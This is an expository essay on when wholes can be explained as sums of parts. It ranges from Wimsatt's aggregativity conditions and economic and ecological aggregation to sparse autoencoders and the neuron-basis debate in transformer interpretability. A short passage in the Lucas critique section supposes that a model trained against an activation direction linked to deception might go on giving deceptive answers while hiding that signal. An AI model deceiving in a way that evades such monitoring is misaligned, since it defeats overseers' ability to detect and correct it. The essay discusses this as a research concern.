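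Wimsatt's main example is a chain of amplifiers, each of which multiplies its input by a fixed factor called its gain. Suppose three amplifiers have gains of 2, 3 and 5. Connected in series, they have a total gain of 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, whatever their order. The total is still 30 if we treat the first two as a single amplifier with a gain of 6. Adding a fourth amplifier with a gain of 4 changes only the size of the total gain, from 30 to 120.

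Because the gains multiply, how much each amplifier adds to the output depends on the others. Wimsatt does not treat this as a violation of linearity, because perceived loudness grows roughly with the logarithm of the signal, so the exponent is what matters. For voltages, the three gains are about 6.0, 9.5 and 14.0 decibels, which add up to 29.5. Whether parts interact can therefore depend on the scale used to measure the whole. Similarly, in a language model, contributions that add up exactly in the logits do not add up in the probabilities.

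Real amplifiers also have limits, which can make their order matter. Suppose the amplifier with a gain of 2 cannot put out more than 10 volts, while the other two have no limit in the relevant range. If it comes first, an input of 1 volt becomes 2, then 6, then 30 volts. If it comes last, it receives 15 volts and puts out 10 instead of 30. Someone who tested the chain only with inputs of 0.1 volts would not notice the difference, because the output would be 3 volts in either order.

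Even for ideal amplifiers, the result depended on connecting them in series. Suppose instead that two of them receive the same input side by side, and the third amplifies the sum of their outputs:

| Side by side | Last | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | (2 + 3) × 5 = 25 |
| 2 and 5 | 3 | (2 + 5) × 3 = 21 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | (3 + 5) × 2 = 16 |

Swapping the two amplifiers in parallel, or moving that pair as a unit to the other side of the third, still leaves the total amplification unchanged, but any other exchange changes it. The earlier result relied on the amplifiers being connected in series, a constraint that seemed too obvious to mention because people usually connect them that way.

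A transformer has this mixed kind of wiring. The heads within a layer run in parallel and their outputs are summed, while the layers run in sequence. Swapping two heads within a layer of GPT-2 small, along with all their matrices, therefore leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but swapping a head in layer 2 with one in layer 9 would almost certainly change them. Heads also resemble the amplifier with a limit, because softmax keeps a head's attention weights between 0 and 1, however strongly query and key match.

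### Mass, volume and critical mass

Wimsatt applied the conditions to a range of properties, and almost none of them met all four. Three of the cases show how differently properties can fail:

| Property | Intersubstitution | Qualitative similarity | Reaggregation | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volume | For some divisions only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Critical mass | If shape and density stay the same | No | Yes | No |

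Mass meets the conditions however one divides the object. So do the other quantities that physics treats as conserved, such as momentum and net electric charge. Wimsatt knew of no other properties that do. Volume does not always add up, because salt and water take up less space once the salt has dissolved than they did separately, and some of the sand poured into a bucket of gravel settles into the gaps.

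Critical mass is the amount of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction. Two lumps of uranium may each be too small to do so but large enough together, because neutrons from one lump split atoms in the other. Adding material can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows. Shape also matters, because neutrons escape more easily from a thin sheet than from a ball. The uranium's behaviour is therefore not aggregative, even though its mass is.

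### Emergence without mystery

People often call a property emergent when the whole seems to be more than the sum of its parts. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, notes that most philosophers define emergence so that it rules out reduction, whereas most scientists call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. He sides with the scientists and defines emergence as the failure of at least one of the four conditions. On this account, a reductive explanation shows how a property of the system results from the properties and interactions of its parts, so an emergent property can have a reductive explanation.

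An electronic oscillator is a good example. It contains a coil, a capacitor and a resistor connected to a source of voltage, and none of these oscillates by itself. They do so only when someone connects them in a closed circuit. Yet the theory of circuits predicts how fast the oscillator will run from the values of its parts. With little resistance, the frequency is approximately

1 / (2π × √(inductance × capacitance))

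This is about as complete a reduction as science offers, and it concerns a property that depends entirely on organisation.

GPT-2 small's ability to name the indirect object is emergent in the same sense, and the circuit that Wang and colleagues found is an attempt to explain it reductively. Emergence in this sense is therefore no reason to think an ability can't be explained, but it does cast doubt on explanations that merely list parts and add up their effects.

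Wimsatt accepts that this is a weak notion of emergence, since almost every interesting property qualifies. It still helps to identify a common mistake. People who describe an organism as nothing but a bag of genes start with the claim that the parts and their interactions explain the whole, which may well be true, but end up making the false claim that the interactions do not matter. Wimsatt suggests that this mistake is most tempting early in a research programme, when nobody yet knows how the parts interact, and that claims become more qualified as the work succeeds. In his example, advocates of the human genome project made sweeping early claims about what the genome would reveal, and the project later had to broaden to include comparisons between species and studies of development.

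### Aggregative models of things that are not aggregative

An equation that adds up parts does not prove that the property itself is aggregative, because a linear approximation can yield an aggregative model of a phenomenon that is not aggregative. Wimsatt compares this to calculus, where almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, even if the whole curve is not straight.

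Levins's own work on fitness contains a subtler case. Suppose that an animal spends a share p₁ of its time in one environment, where its fitness is W₁, and a share p₂ in another, where it is W₂. Levins gave two formulas for its overall fitness:

fine-grained environment: W = p₁W₁ + p₂W₂

coarse-grained environment: W = W₁^p₁ × W₂^p₂

If the animal divides its time equally between environments where its fitness is 0.9 and 0.1, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.3. Neither result depends on the order in which the animal encounters the environments, so both formulas appear to satisfy the conditions for aggregation.

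Wimsatt imagines an enormous checkerboard on which the air is at 0°C over half the squares and at 50°C over the rest. A fruit fly and a water buffalo would each do best at about 25°C, and neither could survive long at the extremes. On squares 10 millimetres wide, both experience a comfortable average. On squares 10 metres wide, the buffalo is still fine, but the fly may die before it gets across. On squares 10 kilometres wide, the buffalo is at risk too. Small squares can be rearranged to form large ones, so fitness depends on the arrangement, although both formulas imply that it does not. Levins derived each formula by assuming that the arrangement did not matter within certain limits, but those limits do not appear in the result.

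In networks, too, it matters how researchers arrived at a sum. Wang and colleagues tested their sum of a position signal and an identity signal at only a few settings. It might fail at other signal strengths, just as the chain of amplifiers could pass every test at 0.1 volts and still fail at other voltages.

### Aggregative with respect to which parts?

A property can be aggregative for one division into parts and not for another. Suppose, for example, that two genes lie close together on a chromosome, one with variants A and a, the other with variants B and b. In one population, half the chromosomes carry AB and half carry ab. In another, AB, Ab, aB and ab are equally common. Every variant has a frequency of 50 per cent in both populations, so anyone who treats the genes as independent parts will predict that, in both, each combination appears in a quarter of sperm and egg cells. This is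 right for the second population, but in the first nearly all the cells will carry AB or ab, because neighbouring genes are usually inherited together. Treating whole chromosomes as the parts gives roughly the right answer for both populations.

Wimsatt concludes that dividing the genome into chromosomes is more aggregative for this purpose, though not completely, because chromosomes come packaged together in sperm and egg cells. Theories are far simpler when the parts are more aggregative. Wimsatt adapts a table from the geneticist Richard Lewontin that gives the number of equations needed to predict how one of ten genes, each with two variants, will evolve. The number is 524,799 without simplifying assumptions and 1,023 if sperm and eggs combine at random. It falls to 10 if the variants of different genes are also statistically independent, and to 1 if the effects of the genes simply add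 up as well.

Parts that add up save so much work that it is reasonable to look for them, and scientists tend to regard them as the natural parts. Wimsatt warns against concluding that these parts are all that matters, since they may suit one question but not another.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neurons are the obvious small parts of a neural network. Interpretability researchers largely stopped using them as units of explanation because many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

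The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons or dimensions. A space with 768 dimensions, like the residual stream of GPT-2 small, can hold only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or less than 4 per cent. If ten other features with random directions are active at equal strength, their combined interference with any given feature is typically about 11 per cent of its size. If several hundred are active, the interference is nearly as large as the feature itself. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. If a network uses superposition, a single neuron takes part in many features, which makes neurons a poor choice of parts.

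Researchers responded by training sparse autoencoders to recover the features. In the basic version, an autoencoder takes a vector of activations a and computes a much longer list of feature strengths f, from which it tries to rebuild a:

f = ReLU(E × a + b)

â = D × f + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all four to minimise

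|a − â|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises using many features at once, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Researchers at Anthropic (2025) described a programme of first identifying such features and then tracing the circuits they form.

A sparse autoencoder makes activations aggregative by construction, because it writes each one as a sum of features plus an error term. But the network's behaviour need not be aggregative, because the next layer applies non-linear functions to the sum, so its response to two features together may differ from the sum of its responses to each. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical feature combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so tracing features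 through an MLP can produce circuits too large to work with.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error can look small and still cause a large loss in performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the residual stream at a single layer with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time. The model then usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate is an extrapolation from scaling curves.

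The features also don't form a unique set. Williams and colleagues discuss feature splitting, in which the number of features an autoencoder finds, and how fine-grained they are, depends on the experimenter's choices. One autoencoder might find a single feature for cars where a larger one finds separate features for taxis and racing cars. Researchers have no principled basis for preferring either list. Any claim that a behaviour results from the sum of a given number of features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder used.

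### The return of the neuron

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour had rested on a misreading. Cammarata had helped to find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. One famous circuit seemed to show the network storing a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, for later neurons to read. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination. The neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape common to both, as Newsroom America (2026) reported in an article on the essay.

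Cammarata blames flaws in the design of InceptionV1 for its confusing late layers. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99 per cent of them were. In smaller versions of the improved network, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. They did not combine unrelated things, although superposition predicts that they would.

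The essay's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately and calls them poles. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The essay attributes much of the remaining disorder to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Because the last phrase does not contain "iy", the neuron's responses look arbitrary to someone who has not seen how it developed.

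Cammarata cautions that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing. The second problem is serious, because a sufficiently flexible notion of "one job" would fit almost any neuron. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tries to avoid this problem by testing predictions. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages in which it fires from random ones with 95 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also replaced neurons with simulations based on their descriptions, which reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating them. These results hold for strong activations, and the paper grants that some neurons really are polysemantic.

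Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on texts about two unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it raises the score of the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

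In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tried using neurons for practical tasks. Neurons chosen by their apparent meaning steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The advantage of explaining a behaviour with neurons is that they belong to the network, so two teams that study the same model have the same neurons, whereas two sparse autoencoders may give them different features. But a behaviour can have intelligible parts without being aggregative. Oscillation is an example, since every part of an oscillator is intelligible. In Shone and Dunlap's own results on factual recall, the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally had meanings related to it, yet it usually took changes to many of them to make the model get the fact wrong.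 One could therefore label each neuron correctly and still not know what would happen if any one of them failed.

### The critics

The response to Cammarata's essay was sharply divided. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that leaves the real problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, because researchers can know a neuron's main function without knowing how millions of neurons together produce an answer.

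inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, put numbers on this gap. Tigges and colleagues had found that their model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent when they silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in its experts, the specialised blocks among which such a model chooses for each token. inneratom-ai took the same rise in error as a budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, which sounds encouraging. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

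Even if each of those neurons has a single clear job, explaining how the model predicts text in general means combining hundreds of thousands of contributions for each token. Explaining one narrow behaviour may take far fewer, and inneratom-ai credit the research organisation Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. So far, inneratom-ai have measured only how many neurons a model needs, not whether 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

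Neurons may be the right parts for some components of a network and features for others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream has much more need for compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The two also differ structurally. A neuron applies its non-linear function to one number, which makes that number a distinctive unit of the computation. Nothing comparable singles out the individual numbers in the residual stream, since one could rotate its coordinates and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the network's outputs. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam likewise predicts that the stream, the MLPs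 and the attention heads will each need their own tool.

### One true decomposition, or many

Much of this dispute depends on the assumption that there is one correct list of parts. Williams and colleagues quote interpretability researchers who speak of "ground truth network features" and of carving networks at their joints. On that assumption, feature splitting is a defect, because at most one of the resulting lists can be right. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption and propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. By that standard, the best parts for controlling a model's outputs may differ from the best parts for detecting deception.

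They also separate two things that researchers call a feature: the internal component, such as a neuron or a direction, and the property it represents. Philosophers disagree about what determines which property a component represents, so a neuron that is polysemantic by one test may not be by another. If what a neuron represents depends on its inputs, the "John" neuron represents at least two things, a piece of software and an evangelist. If it depends on the neuron's effects, the neuron represents one thing, the name John. Further measurement of the neuron will not settle which count is right. The input-based description is more useful for predicting when the neuron will fire, and the output-based one for predicting what will happen if it does.

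Practice is moving in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components, now also studies them at other levels of abstraction. The stated reason is the urgency of present safety work, so the change is only weak evidence that full decomposition is impossible.

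Pluralism about parts still allows some decompositions to be better than others. Once the question is fixed, we can test them against Wimsatt's conditions, which chromosomes met better than genes. But we can always make a decomposition pass by enlarging its parts. If either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, the effects of ablating each one separately do not add up to the effect of ablating both. Treating the pair as a single component removes this interaction from the analysis without changing the network. In the extreme case, the whole network is a single part, so there are no interactions left, but the decomposition no longer explains anything. A useful decomposition has parts small enough to explain the behaviour and few interactions between them, and only experiments on a particular network can show how far it allows both.

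## How economics, ecology and physics pass from parts to wholes

Economists describe millions of households by their total spending, ecologists describe a lake by the total mass of its algae, and physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature. Each of these quantities groups or averages many different parts. Researchers in all three fields have worked out conditions under which such a quantity follows laws that don't refer to the individual parts, and most of these conditions are precise enough to check.

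### Treating several states as one

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states step by step, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Take a chain with three states:

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| State 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Someone who cannot tell state 2 from state 3 sees only state 1 and a group containing the other two. They can still predict moves between the group and state 1 equally well, because the system moves from the group to state 1 with probability 0.2 whether it is in state 2 or state 3, and moves between those two states don't change that probability.

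Mathematicians call such a chain lumpable. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved the general condition, which Tian and Kannan (2006) restate in *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes*. A chain is lumpable for a given grouping if and only if, for every pair of groups A and B,

the total probability of moving from state i into B is the same for every state i in A

The groups then form a Markov chain themselves, wherever the system starts. Once we know which group the system is in, knowing its exact state doesn't help us predict which group comes next. This is close to Woodward's conditional irrelevance, with the next group as the thing to explain.

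Now suppose that state 3 leads to state 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, and stays put with probability 0.1. A system that has just entered the group from state 1 is in state 2 with probability 0.6 and in state 3 with probability 0.4. Its chance of returning to state 1 at the next step is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36. If it stays in the group for that step, it is more likely than before to be in state 2, and its chance of leaving at the following step falls to about 0.26. Predicting when the system will leave the group now requires knowing how long it has been there, even though the next state of the underlying chain depends only on the present one.

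Over a long run, this chain leaves the group at about 29 per cent of steps. That average is wrong for a system that has just entered the group. It also can't predict the effect of an intervention that puts the system into the group, because the effect depends on the state chosen. Total cholesterol has the same defect, because it adds up types of cholesterol that affect the heart differently.

Tian and Kannan also show that the order of two simplifications can matter. Suppose a lumpable system changes state at irregular times, and we want to group its states and keep only the sequence of moves, ignoring their timing. Grouping first gives the same result as grouping last only if the system never moves directly between two states in the same group. Otherwise, moves within a group disappear if we group first but count as steps if we group last. An interpretability researcher who groups heads,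 averages over prompts and then compares models also combines simplifications, and cannot assume that another order would give the same answer.

*Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* describes exact lumpability as rare and instead looks for groupings of states that come as close as possible to a Markov chain, or that are as predictable as possible.

### Perfect aggregation in ecology

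Iwasa, Andreasen and Levin (1987), in *Aggregation in model ecosystems. I. Perfect aggregation*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for exact, or perfect, aggregation in systems whose parts interact non-linearly. Let x be the list of all the populations in a lake and y a shorter list of grouped quantities calculated from x. The aggregation is perfect if the rate of change of y can be calculated from y alone.

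For example, suppose two species of algae grow at the same rate r and suffer equally from crowding, so that each grows in proportion to

r × (1 − total algae / capacity of the lake)

Their total then follows the same rule as each species, so nobody needs to count them separately. But suppose one species grows by 50 per cent a week in an uncrowded lake and the other by 10 per cent. If nine-tenths of the algae belong to the fast species, the total grows by 46 per cent in a week, but if only one-tenth do, it grows by 14 per cent. As the fast species takes over, the growth rate of the total rises, even if nothing outside the lake changes.

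Iwasa and colleagues found that several ecological examples supported grouping variables that are similar in function or complementary. Two species of algae with the same growth rate are similar. The nutrients dissolved in a lake and those inside its algae are complementary in one sense, because whatever leaves the water enters the algae. Their total therefore stays constant in a closed lake, however complicated the uptake process is.

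A good group can therefore contain parts that behave differently. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers take over when someone ablates the name movers, so their combined contribution is steadier than the contribution of either type. That is a reason to group them when explaining accuracy, but it would be a poor grouping for explaining how the network compensates for the ablation.

### Strong links inside groups, weak links between them

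Even when exact conditions fail, grouping may work well if the members of each group affect one another much more strongly than they affect anything outside it. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) studied such systems, which they called nearly decomposable. They showed that one can analyse the short run as if the groups were independent, and the long run with a single variable for each group.

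The average temperatures of two rooms can give the wrong prediction about heat flow between them. Suppose a thick wall separates two rooms in a building that loses no heat, and a thin partition divides each room into two cubicles. The four cubicles are in a row, at 28°C and 12°C in the first room and 12°C and 8°C in the second. The first room averages 20°C and the second 10°C, so going by the averages, heat should cross the wall. At first none does, because the cubicles on either side of the wall are both at 12°C.

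If temperature differences within each room halve every ten minutes, each room will be almost uniform after an hour. From then on, the rate at which heat crosses the wall depends on the difference between the rooms' average temperatures. The rooms may take days to reach the same temperature, and until they do, one thermometer in each is enough to predict how their temperatures will change.

The same reasoning can justify the grouping of states 2 and 3 that failed above. Suppose the system rarely leaves the group, with probability 0.002 from state 2 and 0.006 from state 3, but moves from 2 to 3 with probability 0.1 and from 3 to 2 with probability 0.3. Within a dozen steps it will be in state 2 about three-quarters of the time, whichever state it entered. The chance of leaving settles at about 0.75 × 0.002 + 0.25 × 0.006 = 0.003 per step. The system typically stays in the group for hundreds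 of steps, so the first dozen have little effect on when it leaves.

But this rate depends on how the system moves between states within the group. If someone blocked the move from state 3 to state 2, the system would end up in state 3 and the chance of leaving the group would double to 0.006, even though the probability of leaving from each state had not changed.

*On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models* (Courtois, 1971) states the two underlying theorems for Markov chains. The first is that the links between groups can be weak enough, without being absent, for the groups to behave independently in the short run to any chosen standard of accuracy. The second is that, even after the groups have had time to affect one another, the members of each keep nearly the same proportions as they would have had in isolation. Courtois applied the theory to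 computers shared by many users, treating each level of memory as a single resource with a queue. The simplified model could still represent an abrupt change in performance, in which response time rose less than proportionally with load below a certain level and more than proportionally above it.

The links between groups must be weak in total, not just individually. A state that leads to each of 100 outside states with probability 0.001 has a 0.1 probability of leaving its group at each step. In a network with thousands of components, many individually negligible connections may likewise add up to a large influence.

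The long-run part of the theory is hard to apply to a transformer. The cubicles exchange heat in both directions until they reach the same temperature. During one pass through a transformer, each component affects only later ones, and a group has few layers in which to settle into stable proportions before the rest of the network uses its output. Weak links between two groups of heads can justify studying the groups separately, but not, on their own, replacing each group with an average.

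### When everyone responds alike

In economics, the simplest version of the problem is whether total spending depends only on total income. Suppose one person spends 90 per cent of any extra income and another spends 50 per cent. If 100 of income moves from the second person to the first, the first spends 90 more and the second spends 50 less. Total spending rises by 40 while total income stays the same, so total income alone does not determine total spending.

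In 1953 W. M. Gorman found the general condition. An Engel curve shows how much a person spends on a good at each level of income, with prices fixed. As Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) explain, total demand depends only on prices and total income if and only if everyone's Engel curves are straight lines with a common slope. At given prices, each person's spending on a good must therefore have the form

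spending of person i = aᵢ + b × income of person i

Adding up over everyone gives

total spending = sum of the aᵢ + b × total income

People may differ in aᵢ, so one can spend more than another at every income, but they must share the same b.

Even if everyone has identical tastes, total spending on a good can depend on how income is distributed when each person's spending does not rise in a straight line with income. Suppose that everyone spends nothing on foreign holidays until their income reaches 1,000, and then spends half of any income above that. Two people with 1,000 each spend nothing on holidays. If one has 2,000 and the other has none, their total income is the same, but they spend 500 between them.

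Cherchye and colleagues call Gorman's requirements very demanding. Muellbauer (1976), in *Community Preferences and the Representative Consumer*, relaxed them by letting demand depend on a representative income level that can reflect the distribution of income, not just its mean. This allows some curved Engel curves and differences in taste. If the representative level has to be mean income, Engel curves must again be straight lines. Even the relaxed version can be too strict in practice. Lozada (2023), in *The Perils of Antitrust Econometrics*, warns that methods some economists want to use in competition policy treat market demand as that of a representative consumer, and derives further results on how restrictive this is.

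Fixing each person's share of income also gives a stable total. If the person who spends 90 per cent always receives 60 per cent of total income, and the person who spends 50 per cent receives the rest, together they spend 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 of every extra 100. This figure holds only while the shares stay the same, and it falls to 70 if each person receives half.

The sum of several neurons' activations has the same limitation. Each neuron raises or lowers the logit of "Mary" by some amount per unit of activation. The sum determines the neurons' combined direct effect on that logit only if this amount is the same for all of them, or if each neuron's share of the total stays fixed.

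### How little rational individuals guarantee

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that market demand need not be well behaved even when each person's demand is. Economists had hoped that this property would carry over from individuals to the market. Kirman (1992) explains their result in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, using an economy in which people only exchange goods they already own.

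At given prices, a person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want minus the amount they have. Adding up over everyone gives the excess demand of the market, and prices are in equilibrium when it is zero for every good. If every person has textbook preferences, three properties carry over from individuals to the market:

1. Excess demand changes continuously with prices.
2. Its total value at current prices is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
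3. Only relative prices matter, so doubling all prices changes nothing.

Debreu proved that essentially nothing else carries over. For any function with these three properties, one can construct a population of people with textbook preferences whose total excess demand matches that function at all prices above some minimum, however low that minimum is set. People in a market may therefore collectively buy x when they could have bought y, and later buy y when they could have bought x, which a textbook individual never does. The market may also have many equilibria, some of them unstable.

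Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that the same freedom remains even if everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income, and disappears only when the incomes are exactly equal. Making individuals more alike therefore does not gradually make the market behave like an individual.

These theorems describe what could happen, but not whether real markets often behave this way. They do rule out concluding that a whole has some tidy property just because every part has it. Similarly, each neuron in an MLP does something very simple, but with enough neurons a single layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the function from the simplicity of the neurons. Researchers who study a particular network are better off than Debreu's economist, because they can examine the actual parts and how they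 are connected.

### The representative agent

Many macroeconomists avoided the problem by modelling all consumers as one representative individual whose choices match the totals. Kirman thought this approach deserved "a decent burial", partly because it can give wrong predictions about the effects of policy. In an example by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe, regulators introduce new margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares, but the rule affects only some investors. Economists can construct one representative investor for the market before the change and another for the market after it, but the two differ, so using the first to predict the market's response gives the wrong answer.

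The representative may even disagree with everyone it represents. Michael Jerison constructed a case with two people in which the representative's choices exactly match the sum of theirs, but it prefers situation A to situation B while both of them prefer B. Matching the behaviour of a whole is thus weak evidence that a model also captures what the parts are doing.

Aggregation can also create patterns that look like complicated individual behaviour. Suppose a shock moves two people's spending away from its normal level. Each month, one person's gap shrinks to a tenth of its previous size and the other's to nine-tenths.

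| Month | Fast adjuster | Slow adjuster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.729 | 0.365 |

Each person adjusts at a constant rate, but the average halves in the first month and then falls much more slowly. Anyone modelling this average as the behaviour of one representative person would need an elaborate reason for that person to change pace. Psychologists face a similar problem when they average learning curves over people, because the average curve can have a shape that no individual's curve has.

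Kirman gives the example of total consumption in the United States, which was smoother than the standard theory of saving seemed to predict from changes in total income. Economists tried to explain this by proposing increasingly sophisticated representative consumers. Richard Clarida instead modelled people who all followed the standard theory but differed in age, and their total consumption was as smooth as actual US consumption.

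An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built a model economy of varied households that could neither fully insure themselves nor freely adjust their working hours. They then asked what single household would produce the same totals. It would need unstable preferences, or preferences that break the usual rule that each extra unit of something is worth less than the last. Economists often get similarly odd results when they fit a representative household to American data. In the model economy, at least, the odd preferences came entirely from the aggregation.

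Differences between individuals can also make the total simpler. Hoover (2006), in *Microfoundations and the Ontology of Macroeconomics*, describes an example from John Maynard Keynes. People put their savings into money when interest rates are below what they consider normal, and into bonds when rates are above it. Suppose that people's ideas of normal are spread evenly between 3 and 5 per cent. At a rate of 3.5 per cent, three-quarters of them hold money, at 4 per cent half do, and at 4.5 per cent a quarter. The total held in money falls smoothly as the rate rises, even though each person switches abruptly, and the shape of the fall reflects how opinions are distributed. Jean-Michel Grandmont later gave an example with very varied consumers in which total demand was well behaved even though individuals were assumed only to keep within their budgets.

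### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised the large statistical models that governments used to forecast the effects of policy. As Hoover (2001) explains in *Does Macroeconomics Need Microfoundations?*, these models relied on patterns in past data, and people had produced those patterns while expecting past policies to continue. A new policy would change their expectations, which would change the patterns.

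Suppose every past tax cut was temporary, and households spent 20% of the money and saved the rest. A model fitted to these data will predict that households also spend 20% of a permanent cut. But households that expect the cut to last may spend 90%. The old relation described past spending accurately, but it held only under the policy of temporary cuts.

Many economists concluded that reliable predictions had to start from "deep parameters" (people's tastes and the available technology), which policy supposedly does not change. This is the demand for microfoundations. Cochrane (2023), a macroeconomist, would also like to use evidence about individual firms and people, because relations are difficult to estimate from economy-wide data, but stresses that adding up such evidence is hard.

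Kevin Hoover's main complaint is that representative-agent models apply equations for one person or firm to national totals, as if the whole economy were a single household, instead of adding up what individual people and firms do. Hoover notes that it would be extraordinary for the totals to obey equations of the same form. Suppose that each of two firms produces √(capital × labour). If one has 9 units of capital and 1 of labour and the other has 1 and 9, each produces 3, for a total of 6. If both have 5 of each, they produce 10 in all. Total capital and labour are the same in both cases, so applying the one-firm formula to the totals gives 10 each time, which is wrong in the first case. In a passage that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reprints, Hoover concludes that representative-agent models are just as aggregative as the older models they replaced.

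Defenders answer that the model could be extended step by step to any number of people, so its conclusions already deserve some trust. *Reductionism in Economics* (2022) rejects this as an eschatological justification, meaning one that relies on a promised future. An interpretability researcher makes a similar argument when relying on results from a toy network because the method could in principle be extended to a large one. The researcher would need evidence that the results still hold in the large network.

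Under Lucas's critique, a relation only has to survive the intervention, though Lucas assumed that the stable parameters must concern individuals. As an example of a usable large-scale relation, Hoover cites the US Federal Reserve's practice of changing real interest rates to influence the yield curve, which relates interest rates to the length of loans. Facts about individuals may also change. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, reports the objection that economic policy might alter people's aversion to risk, which would leave a model built on fixed tastes open to Lucas's critique too.

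Hoover also argues that individuals cannot be described independently of the aggregates, since parents saving for their children's education, for example, must form expectations about inflation. Similarly, each head in a transformer reads the running total in the residual stream, so one cannot say what the head will do on a given prompt without knowing that total.

A network's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so it has no direct equivalent of households that revise their expectations of policy. But further training does change the weights. Suppose activity along some direction predicts deceptive answers, and developers train the model to reduce that activity. The model might become more honest, or it might produce the same deceptive answers with less activity along that direction. Developers cannot tell from the original correlation which will happen.

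### Why large numbers give stable averages

Physicists can ignore individual molecules because there are so many of them and because they depend on one another only weakly. If N independent quantities each vary with standard deviation σ, their average has standard deviation

σ / √N

In a large collection of molecules, random deviations in opposite directions mostly cancel. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules, and the number varies from moment to moment by only about one part in five billion. If the volume held only 100 molecules, the number would vary by about 10 per cent.

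Molecules in air collide, so they are not strictly independent, but each strongly affects only a few others at a time. If each item depends on a limited number of others, the average still becomes steadier in proportion to √N, though more slowly at first. This also requires that no single item dominate the total. The average wealth in a town with one billionaire depends mostly on the billionaire, however many other people live there.

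Things go wrong when every item has even a small correlation with every other. If each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ)

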